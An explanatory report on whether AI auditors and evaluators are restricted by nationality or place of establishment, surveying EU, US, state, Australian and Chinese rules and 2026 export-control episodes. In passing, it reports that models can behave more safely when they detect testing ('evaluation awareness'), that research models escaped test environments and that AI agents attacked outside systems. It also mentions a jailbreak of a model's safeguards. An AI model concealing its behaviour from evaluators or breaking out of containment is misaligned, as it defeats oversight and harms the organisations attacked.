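# Domestic-origin requirements for AI auditors and evaluators and their effect on evaluation quality

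## Third-party AI assessment and the kinds of origin rule

Third-party AI assessment is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by an organisation independent of that company. In July 2026 Illinois made yearly outside audits compulsory for major developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In September California created a registry of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Any such law has to specify who may act as an assessor, and it could do so by the assessor's origin. An origin requirement is any rule that admits or prefers assessors by nationality, place of establishment, ownership, staff citizenship or place of testing. Product safety, telecoms and defence have long had such rules, but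 they are new in AI, so most of the evidence on how they affect assessment quality comes from those older fields.

### Who assesses, and what they do

Four kinds of organisation carry out third-party AI assessments: government bodies, specialist evaluators, accounting firms and small start-ups. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models before release with the developers' cooperation. Specialist evaluators, several of them non-profits such as METR, test models for dangerous capabilities or a tendency to deceive. Accounting firms have started to sell AI audits in competition with the start-ups, and *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) cites reports that PwC is furthest along.

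The EU also uses notified bodies, which are conformity assessment bodies (organisations that test or certify products against legal requirements or standards) that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. Notified bodies have long certified medical devices and machinery. Under the EU AI Act, they also assess some "high-risk" AI, mainly some biometric systems and AI inside products that already needed outside certification. The Act lets developers of AI used in lending and social benefits do the assessment themselves, contrary to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), which describes an external assessment for those systems.

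Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. An audit checks whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the conclusions each can support. After three weeks of testing a model through the interface paying customers use, an assessor might report no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After months of access that also included internal documents, the assessor might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Certification adds to either one a formal statement that the product or developer meets the requirement, which buyers and regulators then rely on.

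In practice the categories overlap. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that carry out assessments, include evaluation in their definition of an audit. Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed private assessors, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that these assessors should run "an independent crash-test of the product" rather than only review a company's paperwork. The difference between testing and reviewing paperwork matters for origin rules because paperwork is easy to send abroad, while an unreleased model and the secure hardware for testing it are not.

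### How an assessor gains standing

Most AI assessors today have no official status. Their standing comes from a contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as individually negotiated and so strictly confidential that some developers do not name the evaluators they used. The developer can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor may publish.

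The alternatives all rely on a public body to screen assessors. Accreditation is formal confirmation, usually by a national body, that an assessor is competent. Under notification, the EU's procedure, a member state examines a conformity assessment body, often relying on its accreditation, and reports its name to the European Commission. The body's certificates then count across the Union. Licensing goes further and forbids anyone to do the work without permission. California's AB 1405 comes close to licensing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), from 2029 it bars unregistered persons from conducting "covered" AI audits, meaning assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

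California's companion law, SB 813, is less strict. It lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), the name several US bills use for licensed third-party assessors of AI developers. BSA, a software trade association that opposed the bill, acknowledges that no developer has to hire one. Illinois has ordered audits, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in the accounting publication CPA Practice Advisor, objects that the statute assumes a profession that does not exist.

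If evaluators need accreditation, notification or a licence, a government can add an origin requirement to the eligibility criteria. It has to act through the developer instead when an evaluator's role depends only on a private contract.

### Five kinds of origin requirement

The mildest origin rules concern where a firm is legally established. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a notified body must be a legal entity formed under the law of a member state. A foreign firm can meet such a rule by opening a subsidiary, as the big product-testing groups routinely do. A second legal entity with its own management and insurance is a heavier burden for an AI evaluator with a few dozen staff, though hardly a prohibitive one.

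Under rules on ownership and control, a subsidiary's eligibility depends on who owns or controls it. In 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission decided to refuse recognition to laboratories that test electronic equipment if certain entities it regards as security threats own or control them. Such a laboratory cannot avoid the bar by incorporating locally. It remains barred unless its parent sells it or some arrangement keeps the parent out of its decisions.

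Citizenship rules apply to people. Export controls may restrict foreign nationals' access to certain information about a model, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and the US government grants security clearances, with narrow exceptions, only to its own citizens. Opening a subsidiary only partly helps a foreign firm, because it can hire locally but its experienced staff at home still cannot do the work. Citizenship rules also limit which staff domestic assessors can use, since many AI researchers work outside their country of citizenship.

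A government may also care where the testing happens or where the data is stored. China's compulsory product certification, for instance, generally relies on tests in laboratories designated by the Chinese authorities. A foreign assessor can comply, for the cost of the equipment, by building or renting a local laboratory if the authorities are willing to designate a foreign-owned one.

Order of access is the newest kind of origin rule and the only one with a prominent example from frontier AI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US reviewers see new models before UK AISI tested them. The White House had reportedly dropped the request by mid-October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Formally, such a rule only delays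 the second assessor. The harm depends on how long the developer waits before release, because an assessor who gets access after launch can't get faults fixed beforehand. If the preference is for the government's own testers, a foreign assessor can't avoid the delay by setting up a domestic subsidiary.

### What makes an assessment good

Evaluation quality is how reliably an assessment finds real problems without raising false alarms. It depends on the assessor's competence, access, independence and method. According to a summary from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, California's SB 813 requires IVOs to have appropriate expertise, use credible methodologies and remain independent of the companies they assess. The summary doesn't mention access, which is the factor an assessor can do least about on its own.

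Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and to bring in specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. They expect few organisations to have all of this expertise in the near term, so they prefer a lead auditor with subcontractors.

Evaluators' access ranges from the public version of a product to the model's internals. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators still had only the access that ordinary users have. Deeper access would include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), permission to retrain it, and a version without safety guardrails. An evaluator without that last version may see only refusals, and so cannot tell what the model would do if the guardrails failed.

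An assessor's independence depends partly on money. In financial auditing, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI assessors could stay under that limit, because there are so few frontier developers. Even a non-profit can end up relying on the company it is examining. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, supplied free by OpenAI, to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. These facts show that an assessor's independence from the developer is a separate matter from whether it is foreign or domestic, though they don't show that METR's findings were wrong.

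Even a skilled, well-placed and honest assessor can go wrong by using a poor method. A test may not measure what its name suggests, or may measure it only under artificial conditions. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns of "evaluation awareness": a model that can tell testing from real use may behave more safely during the test, hiding problems from the assessor. Apollo recommends deeper access, including to the model's internals, which makes method depend on access. An audit's scope can also be a problem. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

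Two error rates express the result. The missed-problem rate is the share of seriously faulty systems that an assessor passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound systems that it fails. Suppose assessors A and B each evaluate the same 100 systems, 10 of which have a serious fault. A catches 7 of these and wrongly fails 9 of the 90 sound systems, which gives a missed-problem rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. B catches 2 and wrongly fails 14, for rates of 80% and about 16%. Both fail 16 systems, so their pass rates are identical even though A is much more accurate.

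Lenient certification means passing a product or developer that a competent and disinterested assessor would fail. It raises the rate of missed problems and, if anything, lowers the rate of false alarms, whereas incompetence tends to raise both.

### Why quality is hard to see

Telling A from B requires knowing which systems had faults, and usually nobody outside the developer knows. The standard theory of financial gatekeepers, such as auditors and rating agencies, is that an assessor with many clients should not risk its reputation for one of them. Langenbucher reviews objections to this theory, including that the market cannot reliably observe the failures of many kinds of gatekeeper, even afterwards. AI assessors' failures also seem hard to observe. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations'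 systems. Holz observed in *Who checks what AI can do?* that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Models also change quickly, so an accurate assessment can become misleading within weeks, and a later failure does not prove that the original assessment was bad.

Brundage and colleagues propose measuring audit quality directly by checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and whether a second auditor with equivalent access gets the same result on repeating the audit. Agreement would be useful but inconclusive evidence of quality, since two assessors can miss the same problem. Until such figures exist for AI, the evidence has to come from proxy measures in other fields.

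Waiting times for a certificate show whether a country has enough assessors. They don't measure accuracy, though an overloaded assessor has reason to hurry. Recalls of certified products are a closer measure of missed problems, but their number also depends on how hard the regulator looks, and a developer that patches a model overnight leaves no comparable record. Audit opinions come closest to measuring the two error rates. Auditors must report doubts that a company can survive the coming year, so they miss a problem when a company collapses without a warning and raise a false alarm when a company they warned about survives. The comparison is limited because bankruptcy is a public event with a date, unlike most faults in an AI model.

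### The suspected harms and the reasons for the rules

Origin rules might damage evaluation quality in three ways. They could scatter expertise, because few people can assess frontier models and each country that insists on its own assessors divides that pool further. They could also duplicate infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a more thorough one $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million a year. Separate national audits repeat much of that spending, though a second audit may catch what the first missed. Finally, origin rules could lead to lenient certification if a protected domestic assessor goes easy on a national champion, or if a government short of assessors accredits weak ones. But they could also reduce leniency by limiting assessor shopping, in which a developer picks whichever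 assessor, at home or abroad, it expects to be easiest to satisfy.

Governments have their own reasons to require domestic assessors. The most obvious is security, because deep access exposes model weights to theft and some tests draw on secret knowledge about weapons. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, considers outside assessors particularly helpful in classified areas, where companies may lack the data or expertise. A regulator can also inspect, fine or strike off an assessor within its jurisdiction far more easily than one abroad. Local assessors may know the language, the law and the way people use a system. A country that builds no capacity at home depends on foreign assessors, who may not always be available. These aims can conflict even within a single audit. For the highest level of assurance,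 Brundage and colleagues think assessors may need both security clearances and representation from several jurisdictions.

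## What AI laws and bills say about where assessors come from

Among ten laws, bills, codes and plans from the EU, the United States, Australia and China, only the EU AI Act contains an explicit origin requirement for private assessors. The requirement concerns where an assessor is legally established, which is the mildest kind of origin rule. None of the ten appears to restrict assessors by ownership, staff citizenship or place of testing. Regulators or developers could still exclude foreign assessors under some of the texts without an origin requirement, because these texts give a regulator open-ended licensing powers or let developers set security conditions.

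### The EU's establishment rule

Article 31 of the AI Act contains the establishment rule for notified bodies. The European Commission's *Article 31*, which gives the wording after the July 2026 amendments, also requires them to have legal personality. An American firm's Paris branch would therefore not qualify, because a branch is legally part of its parent, but a French subsidiary would, whoever owned it. Nothing else in the article concerns the nationality of owners or staff, or where tests take place.

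Other conditions in Article 31 may cost an AI evaluator more than setting up the subsidiary. A notified body must carry liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability, and must have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available. It may outsource work, but it needs enough expertise to judge the results. The American firm could therefore have its Californian staff do part of the testing, but its French subsidiary would need qualified staff of its own. The article also bars the body and its assessment staff from helping to design or market high-risk AI systems, and from consultancy that might compromise their judgement. This is a problem for any firm, European or foreign, that both advises developers and tests their products.

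Under Article 29 of the Act, as given in the online edition at ai-act-law.eu, a firm applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. The firm describes the types of AI system for which it claims competence and attaches a certificate from a national accreditation body if it has one. Without a certificate, it has to supply documents that let the authority verify and monitor its compliance. A firm that is already a notified body under another EU product law can reuse its paperwork. A foreign group can therefore choose its supervisor by choosing which of the 27 member states to open its subsidiary in. The establishment rule puts the assessor under a European authority but doesn't ensure that the authority is strict.

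Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets a body formed under the law of a non-EU country do a notified body's work only if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. An evaluator can improve its own competence but cannot secure the agreement, which depends on trade diplomacy. Even an excellent evaluator is therefore excluded if its country has no agreement, unless it sets up a company in the EU.

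The EU took this rule's wording from the template it has used for product safety laws since 2008. Those laws also require testers of toys, lifts and medical devices to have a European legal entity. So the only explicit origin requirement in the group is weak evidence that governments distrust foreign AI assessors in particular.

### Which systems need a notified body

The establishment rule affects only systems that need a notified body, and not all high-risk systems do. The developer of a biometric system may assess it internally if the developer fully applies the official technical standards, but needs a notified body if it doesn't apply them fully or if no such standards exist. AI inside a regulated product counts as high-risk when it is a safety component and the product law requires third-party assessment.

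Even then the manufacturer may avoid a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, a manufacturer whose product law lets it choose a procedure based on harmonised standards keeps that choice after adding high-risk AI to the product. The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component, so AI that only assists users, saves time or improves performance no longer makes a product high-risk.

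The Omnibus lets notified bodies start assessing AI sooner but leaves the establishment rule unchanged. According to the recitals, member states were late in setting up their assessment systems. Where a product law already has a single application procedure, a testing firm can use it to seek designation under both that law and the AI Act. Notified bodies from the older product regimes may also assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They have until late January 2028 to obtain a designation under the AI Act. These measures help incumbents, all of which already satisfy the establishment rule or its equivalent in an agreement, but not specialist AI evaluators from outside the EU.

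Opening a European subsidiary does not help a foreign assessor either when the Commission itself is responsible for the assessment. The Omnibus gives it this responsibility for systems that its AI Office supervises and that need third-party assessment before sale. The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Private assessors, European or foreign, can take part only if the Commission hires them to help. The Commission will probably have few systems to assess, since few chatbots or search tools are high-risk products that need outside certification.

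### External evaluators of general-purpose models

Notified bodies have no role in the AI Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, which covers frontier models. If a model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute, its developer must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI rules, notes that the developer does not have to involve a third party in this evaluation.

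The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign it commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models with systemic risk. There are exceptions, including when a developer has searched for a suitable evaluator but failed to appoint one. The Code does not restrict evaluators' nationality or where they are established. If the EU added such a restriction, fewer evaluators would qualify and developers could rely on that exception more often, so some models might receive no external evaluation instead of the intended European one.

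The European Commission is still working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. In June 2026 its AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on the standards that external evaluators should meet. According to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office would choose participants for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models or for influential work on how to govern such evaluations. The call has no nationality or establishment condition. This is only indirect evidence about the requirements for evaluators, which could differ from the criteria for choosing workshop participants. The workshop also did not cover the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf. Eligibility for that role is a separate matter, as is eligibility for the AI Office's tender for safety work.

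A British or Californian evaluator without a European entity can currently test a frontier model under the Code but cannot certify an AI-based medical device. The EU's origin rule applies to product certification, where testing skills are most common and European firms have decades of practice, but not to frontier-model testing, where expertise is scarcest.

### The federal bills in the United States

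The U.S. Congress has not passed a licensing regime for AI assessors. The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would create two levels of outside assessment. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, would have to hire a third party to audit each year whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months.

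A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the licence. An applicant would submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, its procedure for correcting faults, the names of its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Grounds for losing the licence would include a misleading plan, obsolete methods and a change that compromises this independence. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

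The bill's rulemaking and licensing sections set no conditions on foreign ownership, citizenship, security clearance or location. Its definition of an IVO covers organisations in "interstate or foreign commerce", but this is a standard phrase for the reach of federal power, not a specific provision for foreign assessors.

The bill would require a privately held developer to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more when it registers. An IVO would have to report its funding sources, but the report's stated purpose is independence from the AI industry. Under this text, an IVO with money from a foreign government would have to disclose it but could still receive a licence.

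The independence test may exclude more assessors than a mild origin rule would. In the EU, a notified body must be independent of the developer it is assessing, that developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The American bill requires independence from the industry as a whole. A regulator could read this requirement strictly enough to disqualify evaluators that depend on developers' fees or that use developers' free computing credits, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation. Any later origin requirement would then apply to an already small pool of assessors.

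In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had circulated an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). This discussion draft would have made the director of CAISI the licensing authority and applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Its licensing conditions are nearly the same as the later version's and also include no origin rule. However, the draft distinguishes AI systems by nationality. CAISI would evaluate the products of "foreign competitors" and support allies and partners in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The draft treats foreign models as a security concern but has no such provision about foreign assessors.

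### The state laws

Illinois, California and Virginia legislated on AI assessors in 2026. The Transparency Coalition advised lawmakers on several of the bills, and its summary, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, describes no restriction on foreign or out-of-state auditors in any of them. The summary could have missed a clause, so it is weaker evidence than the text of the federal bills. Federal constitutional law also makes a restriction on out-of-state auditors less likely, because it generally forbids states to discriminate against businesses from other states.

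The Illinois law, SB 315, imposes the strongest audit duty but creates the least administrative structure. It requires a yearly audit and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, but it does not create a state licence for auditors. In practice, the developer decides whether a firm from London or Toronto is competent, and it has reason to choose a firm whose report regulators will accept.

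California, by contrast, began with the assessors. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will draw up standards and procedures for IVOs. Those standards do not exist yet and could include an origin preference. AB 1405, which creates the registry of auditors, became law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

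Whether a foreign firm can register depends on how the bill defines an auditor. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 2025 version defined an AI auditor as any "person, partnership, or corporation" that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party. That definition includes companies from Nevada or Britain. It also limited "covered" audits to those that a state statute requires. If that limit still holds, a foreign evaluator would not have to register when a Californian developer hires it voluntarily, for example to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The Transparency Coalition, however, describes the ban on unregistered auditors as applying to anyone who offers or conducts an AI audit. On that reading, registration would matter much more to foreign evaluators.

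Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 instructs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend a licensing system for IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. The Coalition also suggests that Virginia, with its many government technology contractors, could be a good place for IVO start-ups. A state that hopes to grow a local industry has a motive to favour local firms, but HB 797's instructions for the study include no such preference.

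Federal law might preempt some of these state rules. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party audits, and the clause is aimed at statutes like the one in Illinois. California's registry might survive because its obligations fall mainly on auditors. If it does, a foreign evaluator could need both a federal licence and a California registration.

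### Australia and China

Australia has announced compulsory AI evaluation but has not said who will do it. On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator, mandatory reporting of security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Richard Marles, saying companies need outside assessment of their models, but neither minister named an assessor. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists "third-party model evaluation" among the proposed duties.

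Whether to accept foreign evaluators matters more in Australia than in the United States, because no frontier developer has its headquarters in Australia. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. If Australia accepted foreign evaluators, American developers could submit assessments that they already commission at home. If it required Australian ones, each developer would have to open its models to an additional organisation or leave the market. An obvious domestic candidate is the Australian Government's AI Safety Institute. The government reports that the institute has begun testing frontier systems and works with the international network of such institutes.

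China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The company must also file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Technical requirements from 2024 let the company do the assessment itself or commission a third party, and they do not explicitly exclude foreign firms. But much of the assessment consists of checking whether the model produces politically forbidden content in Chinese, which few foreign evaluators are able or willing to do. The regulator then does its own review and makes the final decision, so a foreign assessor's report would be only one of the documents it considers.

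### Third-party assessment in twenty other jurisdictions

In most countries, a rule on where private AI assessors come from would not yet have any effect. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that, by their definition, host no frontier developer. The group includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI up to the end of July 2026. Ninety of these allow or require self-assessment, and only thirty admit an independent third party. Some provisions are counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

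Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and just two of those put an evaluation duty on the model's developer, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law on AI. The rest are guidance, strategy documents and bills. Schwab and colleagues trace the use of outside assessors mostly to older fields such as banking supervision and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, expects financial firms to have "suitably qualified external parties" review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and accreditation could include an origin condition, but neither bill has passed.

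The survey does not show how common origin rules are, because its findings on evaluation do not sort third parties by nationality or place of establishment. It does suggest that at most thirty of the 136 provisions (22%) could contain an origin rule for private assessors, because the others give such assessors no role. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, partly because governments often do not publish the rules in those areas. Citizenship and clearance requirements are most likely there, so there may be more origin rules than the published civilian law suggests.

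Thirty provisions make a national authority responsible for evaluation. A government institute is a domestic assessor, so a country that relies on one has a domestic evaluation system even without an origin clause. Britain, Japan and Canada all rely on such institutes. Their arrangements restrict much less than licensing only domestic firms would, because foreign evaluators can still work for developers privately. The institutes also cannot compel a developer to act on their findings. Of all the public evaluation bodies in the survey, only the EU's AI Office has that power.

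### How neutral wording could exclude foreign assessors

In the United States, an origin requirement would most likely come from a later regulation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to administer the licensing of IVOs, and its list of required findings is open-ended. An official worried about the theft of model weights could use that power to propose a ban on foreign-controlled IVOs. The proposal would have to go through public consultation, and a court might decide that a nationality bar goes beyond administering the licensing. The June draft would have made a ban easier to justify, because it allowed any additional findings needed to ensure adequate mitigation of catastrophic risks, and an official could easily argue that stolen weights might lead to a catastrophe. The July bill dropped that clause.

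The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to organisations with special expertise, but the subcontractor must meet every obligation that applies to the IVO for that work. Working as a subcontractor therefore might not free a foreign evaluator from the licence's conditions. If the Under Secretary later added an ownership or citizenship condition, it would probably apply to the subcontractor too.

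Developers could also exclude foreign assessors. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill guarantees the auditor access to whatever it reasonably needs, but lets the developer impose security protocols to protect US national security, among other interests. These could include limits on copying and note-taking, and a requirement to read documents on the developer's premises, which would be easier for an assessor in San Francisco to meet than for one in Singapore. A developer might go further and keep sensitive files from the foreign nationals on an audit team. It would have less freedom with an IVO, because those protocols must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A foreign IVO could not override a limit on its access, but it would have to describe any material limit in its report.

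Much depends on how officials interpret the wording of these rules. Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to have qualified staff permanently available but does not specify where. If a national authority took this to mean staff on its own territory, a foreign group could no longer rely on experts in its home country, and the establishment rule would come close to a rule about where staff work. Guidance can have a similar effect. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's model case was the security screening of telecoms suppliers, in which the government's general guidance named no supplier but everyone understood which one it meant.

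Regulators may drift towards choosing assessors by origin because it is easier to check than quality. An authority that cannot easily rank applicants by skill may rely on facts it can find in a document, such as a registered address, an existing accreditation or earlier government work. Each of these favours domestic firms to some degree, but none directly measures whether a firm can find a dangerous fault.

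The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would require a yearly report to Congress on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry, which might at least make such effects visible. The EU and state texts have no obvious equivalent. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who may assess | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force; amended July 2026 | Notified bodies; the Commission for systems under the AI Office | Establishment in a member state, or in a country with an EU agreement |
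| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Voluntary | Qualified independent evaluators of the developer's choice | None; qualification standards still in preparation |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Licensed IVOs; competent third parties for the yearly compliance audit | None; regulator could try to add one |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | IVOs with a licence from CAISI | None; open-ended licensing findings |
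| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | Independent third-party auditors | None reported |
| California SB 813 | Enacted 2026 | IVOs that the state designates | None reported; standards still to come |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | Registered auditors, for covered audits | None reported |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026; study only | Undecided | None so far |
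| Australian frontier AI plan | Government announcement, November 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Chinese generative AI rules | In force since 2023 | The company or a third party, followed by state review | None by name; the state makes the final review |

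## Restricting foreign evaluators' access to unreleased models

A government can favour domestic evaluators without a licensing rule. Nobody can test a model before its release without the developer's consent, so a government with influence over the developer can influence who evaluates the model. In 2026 the US government used this influence first through an export-control order and later through an informal request. Both affected UK AISI, which has no legal right to test American models and relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.

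American testers already had early access. By May, CAISI had testing agreements with five US developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before any "trusted partner" receives them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

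### The June order against foreign nationals

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the public version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is restricted and has some safeguards lifted. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

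The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem, Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

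UK AISI, the US government and several private organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. As Anthropic described it, the order then barred UK AISI's non-American staff from using the model to check how serious the Amazon finding was. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

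The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the restrictions on both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request before a launch.

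### How export controls reach an evaluator's staff

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. This can include indirect use, such as when an employee's software passes requests to the restricted model in the background, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An American evaluator that employs a Canadian researcher might therefore need a licence before that researcher could work on the model. Export law normally treats permanent residents like citizens, so the burden falls mainly on staff with temporary visas and on offices abroad.

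A nationality rule can give members of the same team different access. UK AISI is a British government body, but an American, Xander Davies, leads its red team, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June he might have kept access to the models while his British colleagues lost it, if the US government did not also count providing the service to London as an export.

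It is unclear whether the government has this power. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Most evaluators test models through this kind of remote access. A bill in Congress would let the department regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that the department lacks the power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued. If a court sides with the customer, export law might no longer stop a foreign evaluator from testing remotely, though it could still stop a developer from sending the weights abroad.

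### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

In September the White House relied on a request instead. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. No developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only US organisations had access for the time being and that it was working with the US government to include international partners.

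The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, as Stan reported.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the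 Telegraph's account that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes.

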